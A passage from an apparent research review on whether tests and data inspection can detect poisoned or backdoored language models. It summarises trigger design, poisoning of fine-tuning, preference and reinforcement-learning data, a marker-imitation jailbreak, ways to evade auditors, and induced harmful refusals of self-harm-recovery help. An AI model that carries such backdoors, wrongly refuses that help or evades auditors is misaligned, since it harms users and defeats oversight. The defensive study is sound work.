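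Word counts did forecast over-refusal. The groups named more often in the harmless part of Anthropic's dataset tended to meet more refusals later. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fixing such an imbalance can make a model easier to attack.

The number of attack types in the data is the most promising predictor of resistance to unfamiliar attacks. It can be counted without a model, and adding three types halved TAP's success. However, the evidence comes mainly from one dataset, and in the experiments in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, discussed earlier, variety helped but was not essential. The count also would not have predicted the differences between the two models trained on WildJailbreak examples, because their attacks came from the same source. TAP worked better against the model trained on ordinary answers, while GPTFuzzer worked better against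 the one trained on the new format. A single quality score that ranked either dataset above the other would therefore have been wrong about one of the two attacks.

An assessor can still find attacks to test by reading the data. Every ReSA example follows the same pattern, with fixed markers around the safety check, and anyone who opened the file would notice it. An attacker might imitate the pattern to make the check appear already finished. Cao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. When they combined the imitation with PAIR prompts, attack success rose from 10% to 22%, but it changed little when they combined the imitation with the other attacks. They suggest rejecting any user message that contains the markers, a precaution that nobody would have derived from a dataset quality score.

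## Can tests of the model find what was planted in its data?

Nobody had tampered with the datasets in those experiments, so ordinary attacks might expose gaps and mistakes in the data. A planted backdoor is harder to find because the attacker picks the trigger.

If an attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/n. After 500 failed attempts, an assessor can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.6%, and after 3,000, that it is below about 0.1%. But these bounds hold only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker can draw them differently.

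If a test input contains the trigger with probability q, the chance that at least one of n inputs contains it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| How often test inputs contain the trigger | Chance that 500 inputs include it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | about 3 million |

A backdoor with the rarest of these triggers adds at most one failure per million test inputs, far below the 0.6% bound. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request and may succeed nearly every time.

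A test that includes the trigger may still not expose the backdoor. If the backdoor works only 30% of the time, the top row's chance of exposing it falls from 99.3% to 78%. Many triggers also work only alongside a harmful request, so an assessor who happens to use one in a harmless prompt sees nothing unusual. In the earlier formula for the risk that remains after a clean test, d was the chance that the tests would expose a backdoor. The example set d at 20%, which corresponds to a trigger in about one input in 2,200 if there are 500 tests and the backdoor always works.

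### How few examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models were generally trained on more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, yet they worked about as well on it as on the smallest model.

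Policy data gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful questions but answer them when three Latin-sounding words followed. An automated search for a formula to describe the attack success rate (ASR) produced

ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is now the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 50, it gives about 86% for both. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it's safer to rely on the general pattern than on the exact numbers. The pattern also appeared in a commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch to German after the trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had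 1,000 examples or 100,000.

One of the poisoned Llama models refused every harmful question without the trigger and answered 96% of those with it. A tester guessing three-word phrases at random from a 50,000-word vocabulary would have a 1 in 125 trillion chance of hitting the trigger with each guess. A near miss could also reveal the backdoor, because the model answered 7% of harmful questions that ended in a similar but incorrect phrase. But in a separate experiment, when the team continued pre-training a poisoned model on clean text, near misses soon stopped working while the backdoor itself faded slowly, so further training can make a backdoor harder to find before removing it.

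### What later training removes

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a backdoor planted early has to survive the later ones. Souly and colleagues taught models to switch to German, then imitated safety training by giving them German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia-6.9B, an open model. This test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew what the backdoor did and could train directly against it. But they also say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

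In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone poisons more than one training stage. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. Replacing 2% of the refusals, about 90 examples, with harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger raised the attack success rate above 90%. Training on clean preference data then reduced the rate to nearly zero with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

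The result changed when the team poisoned the preference data too. For DPO, they reversed the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appeared. The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B.

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

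Sanderson and colleagues say the last row has the same 1.5% budget as the second row but uses it better. But the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. So a very small amount of poison in the fine-tuning data made poison in the preference data more effective. The combination mattered more with PPO. Poisoned preference data did little alone, even at 5%, but worked in the larger models when the fine-tuning data were also poisoned. The smallest model resisted that combination.

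Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their results support a narrower claim, because in the successful attacks the stage that would have suppressed the backdoor was itself poisoned. When they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned PPO stage, the later poisoning did not revive the backdoor. An assessor still has reason to worry, because a developer who accepts doubtful fine-tuning data, expecting later training to clean up the model, is relying on the preference data being sound.

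### Triggers that people really use

In 2024 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that an attacker who poisons preference labels can plant a general-purpose jailbreak triggered by the word "SUDO", which would look odd in a collection of ordinary conversations. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, used angry sentences as the trigger instead. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 of them, grouped similar ones, and took a representative from each group. They attached these sentences to violent requests in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and reversed the labels, so that the more harmful answer became the preferred one.

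When 1% of the preference data was poisoned with angry sentences as the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with angry sentences it had not seen in training. With 10% poisoned, it gave harmful answers to 86%. Some of these answers may not be due to the planted trigger. When the trigger was "SUDO" instead, the model still gave harmful answers to 48% of such requests with 1% of the data poisoned and 51% with 10%. The two models poisoned with angry sentences also gave harmful answers to 24% and 28% of ordinary inputs.

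People write angry messages, so a test set might well include some, but the assessor could still overlook the backdoor. Suppose five of 500 test inputs are angry and violent. The model with 1% poison would fail on three or four of these and on about 119 of the other 495. The assessor would reject such a weak model anyway, but would have no reason to suspect that someone had planted anything. Grouping the results by tone would help only if the test set had many more angry inputs.

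An attacker choosing a trigger therefore faces a trade-off. A strange password is almost impossible for a tester to guess but stands out in the data, whereas an everyday tone or topic blends in but is more likely to occur in a test.

### Poisoning tasks that a program scores

IH-Challenge and similar methods replace human preference labels with programs that check the model's answers. Sanderson and colleagues left one such method out of their experiments because it uses no outside preference labels, which in their view makes it essentially robust to preference poisoning. But an attacker can poison the tasks instead. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026; not the IH-Challenge team) planted a backdoor this way without changing the checking program.

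The team added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the data, to mathematics, science and programming tasks used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each prompt paired a harmful request with an ordinary task that a checking program could score, and its instructions made the model more likely to earn the reward if it complied with the request. The program correctly scored the ordinary task, which was all it had to do, so an auditor who reviewed every line of its code would not find the attack.

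When given the trigger, five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters produced harmful answers 9% to 25% of the time before training on the poisoned data and 60% to 76% of the time afterwards. The trigger is a long set of instructions that is already a weak jailbreak. On one public test, adding it raised attack success against an unpoisoned 7B model from 2% to 18%. With the trigger, attacks on the poisoned version succeeded 59% of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger's length makes it easier to detect for someone who looks for it. But a tester is unlikely to write the same instructions by chance.

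They also compared this attack with poisoned fine-tuning, using 200 poisoned examples for each and Qwen2.5-3B as the target.

| Measure | Original model | Poisoned fine-tuning | Poisoned reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with the trigger, familiar kinds of request | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Attack success with the trigger, unfamiliar kinds of request | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
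| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6 | 25.5 | 32.1 |

An assessor who compared safety scores before and after training might notice the poisoned fine-tuning, which lowered the score by about eight points. The reinforcement learning attack was harder to notice because it lowered the score by 1.5 points, roughly as much as training on clean tasks did. It was also more useful to an attacker because it carried over better to unfamiliar harmful requests.

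### Poisoned data that raise test scores

A conventional backdoor leaves ordinary performance alone. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, set out to improve it, because developers often choose training data that raise their scores on a public benchmark. For an attack to count as a success, the poisoned data had to satisfy two conditions:

Score(trained model, B) − Score(baseline, B) > 0, and a high ASR(trained model, T)

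Here B is the benchmark and T is a separate set of inputs containing the trigger, which the developer never sees. The team tried three tasks on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, with five ways for the poison to reach the training data. The benchmark score improved in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%.

In the scenario most relevant to policy data, the attacker supplies only a training dataset, and the developer tests the model on an unaltered benchmark. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the trigger was option labels written as "(A)" instead of "A.", and the planted behaviour was to pick the first option. For TweetEval, which asks whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative, the trigger was any text about AI, and the planted answer was "negative". For FalseReject, which measures over-refusal, the trigger was a harmless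 request about preventing or recovering from self-harm, or about reducing the harm from drug use, and the planted behaviour was a refusal.

| Task and share of poison | Qwen score, before and after | Qwen attack success | Gemma score, before and after | Gemma attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5% | 61.3 → 63.6 | 95.8% | 55.5 → 59.1 | 100% |
| TweetEval, 10% | 56.5 → 73.8 | 99.7% | 52.0 → 72.6 | 100% |
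| FalseReject, 2% | 53.0 → 90.3 | 91.7% | 50.2 → 86.6 | 99.7% |

Of the three, only FalseReject is policy data in the sense used here. A developer who added the poisoned dataset would see over-refusal drop sharply and might conclude that the data were excellent. But the trained Qwen model refused 92% of people who asked for help with the target topics. The attack makes the model violate its policy by withholding help from people who may be in danger, rather than by producing anything forbidden.

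The poisoned examples were 2% of the whole training set but about a fifth of its over-refusal data. Of the 13,300 training examples, 12,000 taught general skills and 1,300 concerned sensitive but harmless requests. All 266 poisoned examples were among those 1,300, and they taught the model to refuse.

The benchmark also could not have exposed the fault, because Wu and colleagues used only prompts on other topics. An assessor whose test included 20 requests about self-harm recovery would probably have seen nearly all of them refused. Some of those refusals might have been ordinary over-refusal, since the baseline model did poorly on harmless requests in general and the main results give the refusal rate on the target topics only after training, but the assessor would still have found the problem. The MMLU trigger is just as easy to expose. An assessor who repeats the test with bracketed labels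 would see the score fall to about a quarter if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, because the model always picks the first option.

In the FalseReject test, the baseline model had no over-refusal training data, so the 37-point gain shows the value of having such data, most of which was sound. Adding more poison in this scenario reduced the gain. A clean version of the dataset would probably have scored higher, but a developer who had only the poisoned version could not make that comparison. Wu and colleagues ran each combination once, so the smaller MMLU gains of 2.3 and 3.6 points are less certain than the others. They did not study whether real developers would adopt poisoned data like this.

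### When the benchmark is poisoned too

In three of the other scenarios, the attacker poisons the benchmark's test questions, and the developer trains on them or on rewritten versions. Wu and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase the questions. In one scenario, they also removed any paraphrase too similar to an original, a common precaution against contaminated scores. After paraphrasing, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time, with or without this filter.

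The paraphrasing removed rare words entirely and almost always removed invisible characters, but it left the bracketed labels and the topic of AI in place. Paraphrasing is therefore a useful defence against password-like triggers, which testers are least likely to guess. It does little against triggers that form part of the meaning or layout, but testers can find those more easily by varying topics and formats.

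In the remaining scenario, the attacker controls both the training data and the benchmark. The team worded the instructions for each MMLU question in one of four equivalent ways, and the wording gave away the position of the correct answer. A model that learned this from the training data scored over 99%, compared with 63% for Qwen and 56% for Gemma before training. A private test without the giveaway would show that the improvement was false, as CAISI's unpublished tests did for a developer's chosen benchmarks. The private test would not reveal the backdoor unless it contained the trigger.

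### Why preference poisoning worked in one experiment and not another

When Wu and colleagues tried their attack with DPO, it transferred only partly. They altered 10% of the pairs so that the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI and the rejected one did not. On new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models had still learned the poisoned ranking almost perfectly. After training, Pythia gave the negative answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%.

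This may be because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. For example, the probability of the negative answer could rise from one in a billion to one in a million while that of the rejected answer stays at one in ten million. That would reverse their ranking, but the model would still almost always write something else.

Poisoned labels can still compromise a model trained with DPO. Sanderson and colleagues reached 92.8% by poisoning only the DPO data, at 1.5% of the pairs. Their labels rewarded harmful answers to harmful requests, while Wu and colleagues tried to make a model volunteer an opinion. The models and training settings also differed, so the cause of the gap remains uncertain. An assessor can't tell from the number of poisoned pairs how the finished model will behave, and needs to test it.

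### Laboratory results and real attacks

In all of these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models or their own copies of someone else's. Even the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo affected only versions the team had fine-tuned itself. The experiments show that certain attacks work once poisoned data are in the training set, but none documents an attacker poisoning a model that the public uses.

Poisoning training text from the web looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share their 250 documents made up of the largest model's training text. Policy data more often come from contractors. An attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how practical this is much less.

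Successful tampering may never be discovered, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. It does not suggest that they are common, either.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

The easiest way to improve on random sampling is to vary the inputs systematically. An assessor who runs the same 500 questions in ten layouts makes 5,000 attempts and is certain to include any trigger that consists of one of those layouts. The same approach works for tone, topic, language and the position of a request in a conversation. It takes far fewer attempts than sampling at random until a rare layout appears, but it doesn't help find a password of three unusual words.

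Other methods examine the model as well as its answers. Some try to reconstruct the trigger by generating candidate phrases, or by looking for suspicious components inside the network and working back to the text that activates them. Others train a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones by their internal patterns. Most of these methods need the model's parameters, which an outside assessor of a closed model may not have, but they don't need its training data. They are therefore a reason to give assessors deeper access to the model, and they weaken the claim that only the data can reveal what someone planted.

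A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences against their angry triggers, using Llama-3.2-1B with 10% poison. Without any defence, unseen triggers succeeded 76% of the time. The best defence, which merges the suspect model with others, reduced this to 53%, and the other five left it between 70% and 75%.

Guo and colleagues found that how well a defence works depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Two backdoor defences cut the attack's success rate from about 79% to 29% and 24% when the backdoor was planted through poisoned fine-tuning. When it was planted through reinforcement learning, the same defences cut the rate from 69% to only 57% and 61%. The team attributes the difference to fine-tuning creating a shallow link between particular words and particular answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes how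 the model decides what to do. A defence's success against one kind of backdoor is therefore poor evidence that it will work against the other.

All of these teams also knew the trigger when they measured how well a defence worked. An assessor who applies the same defence to an unfamiliar model has no triggered inputs to try, and so cannot tell whether the model still has a backdoor, had one that the defence removed, or never had one.

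### Models that change after the test

A customer might train a model further after an assessor has passed it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of ordinary testing beforehand can guarantee how the model behaves after that training. The paper defines a set of forbidden pairs, each an input and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is statically aligned if it produces none of the forbidden answers. It is robust to a given set of new data if it still produces none after one training step on that data, whatever the size of the step.

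The proof relies on different parameters being able to produce identical behaviour. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and outputs w₂ · w₁ · x. One version has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the other has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x for every input, so no test can distinguish them. Each version is then trained for one step on a single example with input 1 and target 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first version's output for that input rises from 1 to about 1.02, but the second version's rises from 1 to about 2 because its large first parameter magnifies the change to its second parameter.

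Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They rewrite part of a network as W₂W₁ and replace the two matrices with W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁. A and its inverse cancel, so the network behaves as before. But A affects how the network changes in training, and in a large enough network they can choose A so that one training step on harmless data makes the network produce a forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers they can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters. Since the original and altered networks give identical answers until the update, even an assessor with unlimited queries could not distinguish them.

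This proves that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. To show the effect in language models, the team created it deliberately by minimising

L(θ; safe answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; harmless data); harmful answers)

where L is the usual training loss, θ the model's parameters and η the size of one training step. The first term teaches the model to give safe answers now. The second makes it give harmful answers after a single step on harmless data. The resulting models passed standard tests of privacy, jailbreak safety and honesty, then failed after that one step. Someone who did this would need control of the training process, which is much more than a contractor who supplies bad labels has.

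The result matters most for open-weight models and for services that let customers fine-tune. If nobody trains a model after the assessment, the proof doesn't weaken the test results. If customers will train it, the assessor can train a copy further and test that, as Hsiung and colleagues did. This would catch a fault that the assessor's chosen data activate, but could miss one that only a customer's data activate.

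Training records would not settle the matter either, because someone could edit the first two-parameter model's parameters to turn it into the second without changing the record of the policy data.

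## Can inspecting the data find what matters?

Tests can miss a backdoor if none of their inputs contains the trigger. But when an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the poisoned examples usually contain both the trigger and the behaviour it sets off, so an auditor with the dataset can look for them without having to guess the trigger. Whether the auditor finds them depends on the method, the size of the dataset and how much the auditor already knows about the backdoor.

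The simplest method is to read a random sample, as Chehbouni and colleagues did when they labelled 4,200 of about 42,000 conversations in Anthropic's preference data. A sample of that size measures common faults well. If 40% of the answers are harmful, the estimate will usually be within 1.5 percentage points of that figure. The sample is much less reliable for measuring a fault that affects a few dozen examples.

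An automatic classifier can check every example, but it mainly finds the kinds of harm its developers trained it to recognise. Provenance checks trace where the data came from but don't cover its content. When examples contain program code, an auditor can run the code to see whether its behaviour matches the label. Data attribution, which estimates which examples produced a given output, requires the model as well as the data.

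### Searching ten million items or 42,000

When poison is rare, most of a scanner's warnings can be false even if the scanner is very accurate. Let c be the share of poisoned items that it flags, f the share of clean items that it wrongly flags, and m the share of the dataset that is poisoned. The share of flags that are correct is

c·m / [ c·m + f·(1 − m) ]

Suppose c is 99% and f is 0.1%. The table shows how this scanner would perform on a hypothetical pre-training corpus and a hypothetical policy dataset about the size of Anthropic's.

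| | Pre-training corpus | Policy dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 million | 42,000 |
| Poisoned items | 250 | 42 |
| Poisoned items flagged | about 248 | about 42 |
| Clean items flagged | about 10,000 | about 42 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 2.4% | about 50% |
| Time to check every flag, at a minute each | about 171 hours | about 1.4 hours |

Both columns assume the same scanner, but poison makes up 0.1% of the policy dataset and only 0.0025% of the corpus. An attacker can't easily avoid this by poisoning a smaller share of the data, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends little on the size of the dataset. If the policy dataset also contained 250 poisoned items, about 86% of the flags would be correct.

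Reading a sample also works better on the smaller dataset. A random 10% of the policy dataset, or 4,200 items, contains at least one of the 42 poisoned items with probability 1 − 0.9^42, or about 98.8%. A random sample of the same size from the corpus would contain at least one only about 10% of the time.

The reviewer still has to recognise a poisoned item, though. If v is the chance of recognising one on sight, the chance that the 10% sample exposes the poison is

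1 − (1 − 0.1v)^42

This is 88% when v is one half and 34% when v is one tenth. If the poison looks exactly like ordinary data, v is zero and reading more doesn't help.

An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the policy data, not the whole pre-training corpus. But even a perfect audit of the policy data would not find a backdoor planted in pre-training.

### Checking references and code

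SecureCode is an open dataset that teaches models to write secure code. Each example shows a vulnerable program, explains the danger and gives a safe alternative. Its developer audited it after publication and described the results in *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed*. AI agents tried to refute each claim in the dataset, and a claim survived only if they failed.

Most of the claims about real incidents were inaccurate or invented. The web security examples contained 1,379 references to incidents and to entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The developer removed 802 CVE references because they did not match the flaw in the example. Of the 747 examples about AI systems, 613 presented invented scenarios as documented cases, often with precise but made-up losses.

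The audit found that only 25 of the 1,412 examples about web security and three of the 750 about AI could have taught a model to write code with the wrong fix or none. In seven of the 25, the program labelled secure still contained the flaw it was supposed to fix. In the others, the answer addressed a different problem. These defects affected about 1% of the examples, but an auditor who scored the dataset by its false references would have rated it as terrible.

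One of the defective AI examples shows why running code can reveal more than reading it. The program was meant to remove passwords and other secrets from training data, but it gave every piece of text a score of zero, so it never removed anything. The code looks protective when read, but anyone who ran it on a made-up password would have seen the password come out unchanged.

The developer also found that 11.6% of the test set had near-duplicates in the training data, and eliminated this overlap by dividing the data differently. He then retrained the models but published no comparison of how secure their code was before and after. The audit therefore shows that inspection can find real faults in a dataset of about 2,000 examples, but not how much those faults mattered.

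### Starting from known bad examples

A reviewer who has already seen a few bad examples can search for others like them. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, using a dataset close in size to the invented one. They hid 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, a public dataset, among about 41,700 others. In a second experiment, they used 65 unsafe answers from XSTest-Response, whose content is more openly harmful.

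Their method compares gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers that describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. The influence score of a training example z is

influence(z) = η · cos( gradient of known unsafe examples, gradient of z )

Here η is the average learning rate, which doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every example. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ignoring η, if the known examples push two parameters by (3, 4), an example that pushes them by (6, 8) scores 1 and one that pushes them by (4, −3) scores 0. The real gradients had 8,192 numbers each after compression.

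The team found the known unsafe examples by screening the dataset with Llama Guard, a classifier, and having people check the candidates, which always numbered fewer than 200. The method therefore needs a small set of confirmed unsafe examples before it can find more. The table shows how many unsafe examples were among the 100 that each method ranked as most suspicious. The last column shows the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B after the team removed those 100 and retrained the model. Without any removal, the rate was 50%.

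| Method | Found, of 97 from ToxicChat | Found, of 65 from XSTest-Response | Attack success after removal, XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16 | 19 | 25% |
| Llama Guard | 33 | 57 | 50% |
| Wildguard, another classifier | 46 | 59 | 15% |
| Attribution, using Llama-3-8B | 51 | 57 | 5% |

Attribution found more of the unsafe examples from ToxicChat than any other method, but it still missed almost half, so no method came near the invented scanner's 99% there. On XSTest-Response, Wildguard did slightly better than attribution.

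Llama Guard and attribution each found 57 examples from XSTest-Response, yet the retrained models behaved very differently. Pan and colleagues say attribution did better because it favours the examples that affect the model most. If so, the number of bad examples an audit finds is a poor measure of how much it improves security. But the test had only 20 prompts, so the gap between attribution and Wildguard is just two answers.

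Removing half of the bad examples may also leave enough to make a model unsafe. After Pan and colleagues removed the 51 ToxicChat examples that attribution had found, the retrained Llama model still complied with 26 of 30 harmful test prompts. A version trained only on ordinary conversations complied with 20, so the remaining examples probably explain only part of the failure. They also warn that an attacker could manipulate influence scores to hide unsafe data.

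### Tracing one bad answer

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for models that complete program code. It needs only the training data and one report of a bad answer. A language model first summarises what is unsafe about the reported code. A search tool then compares the unsafe code with every file in the dataset and keeps the 500 closest matches. Finally, the language model checks those 500 for the same unsafe logic.

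In most of the experiments, the team hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed no more than about 3% of the poisoned files across eight kinds of attack, and retraining without the files it found cut attack success to 3% or less. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In one case, it also flagged 40 clean files. The false-positive rate was only 0.05%, but just a third of the flagged files were poisoned. A person could still check all 60 in an hour.

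Gao and colleagues also tried methods that don't start from a reported failure. A standard code analyser missed disguised flaws, a language model asked to spot them was ineffective, and grouping files by similarity did not separate poisoned files from clean ones. CodeTracer did much better on the same kind of data, largely because it started from a reported failure. It therefore can't be used until the backdoor has produced a bad answer that somebody notices. An assessor could use such a tool before release to explain a failed test, but not to search for a fault that no test has exposed.

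The low false-positive rate may not hold elsewhere. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three unsafe patterns in the study are common in ordinary code, so the rate means little unless the clean files included enough of them. The same language model wrote the summaries and judged the matches, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested two attacks designed to fool CodeTracer, and it missed only a few percent of the poisoned files. Nobody has shown that CodeTracer works as well on refusals or preference labels, where the fault may be a reversed ranking with no distinctive code to match.

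### Using the data to choose tests

In 2025, Anthropic researchers, including Samuel Marks, described an auditing game in which a team knows that something is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model and tries to identify its hidden objective. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) set a harder task, in which the auditor also had to recognise when nothing was wrong.

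They fine-tuned eight OpenAI models with published attacks and five with benign data. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, examined each model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. They varied what the auditor could use. The table shows the share of attacks it detected with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of benign models.

| What the auditor could use | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms |
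|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A fixed set of harmful prompts | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and harmful prompts adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and a tool to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data were the most useful single source, but they helped most when the auditor used them to design a test. In two of the attacks, all the readable examples were harmless and the harmful ones were written in a code. In one audit, the auditor worked out the code from three examples and then asked the model a harmful question in it. The model before fine-tuning gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. A tester without the data would have had no reason to try this.

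The results for 1% false alarms are unreliable because there were only 100 audits of benign models, so a single false alarm is 1%. When the auditor had everything except the tool to run code, detection was 4.2% at this threshold but 59.5% when 5% false alarms were allowed. The comparison between training data alone and questions alone doesn't depend on the threshold.

Some attacks were hard to find even with access to the data. In one, only 1% of the examples were harmful, and the auditor usually missed them when it read a few lines at a time. It succeeded when other models summarised every part of the dataset. Egler and colleagues say attackers can still often evade their auditor, and might add examples to distract it or persuade it that the dataset is safe.

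This is the best evidence that access to the data improves a security verdict. It supports using the data to choose tests more strongly than it supports scoring the data separately. However, the auditor had the model from before fine-tuning and could assume that this earlier model was harmless. An outside assessor of a finished commercial model might have neither advantage.

### Insecure code that changes behaviour elsewhere

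An auditor may find a fault in the data and still underestimate its effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also began to praise Nazi ideology, give dangerous advice and claim that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developer did not intend. The figure was zero for the original model and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning.

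Inspecting the data can find the cause, but predicting its effect is harder. A programmer with security training would see the flaws in the code, and a code analyser would flag many of them, though a reader without that training could easily miss them. A reviewer who noticed the flaws would probably expect the model to write bad code, but would have no reason to expect it to recommend murder.

The effect also depends on what the user asked for. Training on the same code did not cause the broader misbehaviour when the user in each example requested insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. A scanner that examined only the code would give both datasets the same rating.

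Ordinary safety tests could miss the change too. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test that counts refusals would show little wrong. The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger was present. An assessor who found thousands of unexplained security flaws in the data would have a reason to test much more widely.

In another experiment, no single example was harmful. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that trained a model on the good goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the model was told that the year was 1984, it adopted the evil goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is set in that year. The model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. This defeats a filter that removes suspicious examples one at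 a time. A reader who recognised the character might foresee the result, but only by considering what the examples have in common.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some data can pass on a fault that no reader could see. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

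The same thing happened with a dangerous trait. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make a misaligned teacher, had it write number sequences, and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, although the team had discarded every wrong answer and every solution that a language model judged suspicious.

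Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits in three ways. They read the most common outputs, asked a language model to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it picked up the preference without training. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

Their mathematical explanation is that imitating a teacher on any text moves the student towards the teacher, if both started from the same parameters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that produced the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs for some text respond to a change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by approximately JΔ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, one small training step changes its parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is proportional to

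Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The subject of the text affects J but can't reverse the direction. The proof covers only a small step, but it explains why removing references to owls doesn't remove the preference. It also explains why the effect depends on a shared starting point. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because they started from the same parameters.

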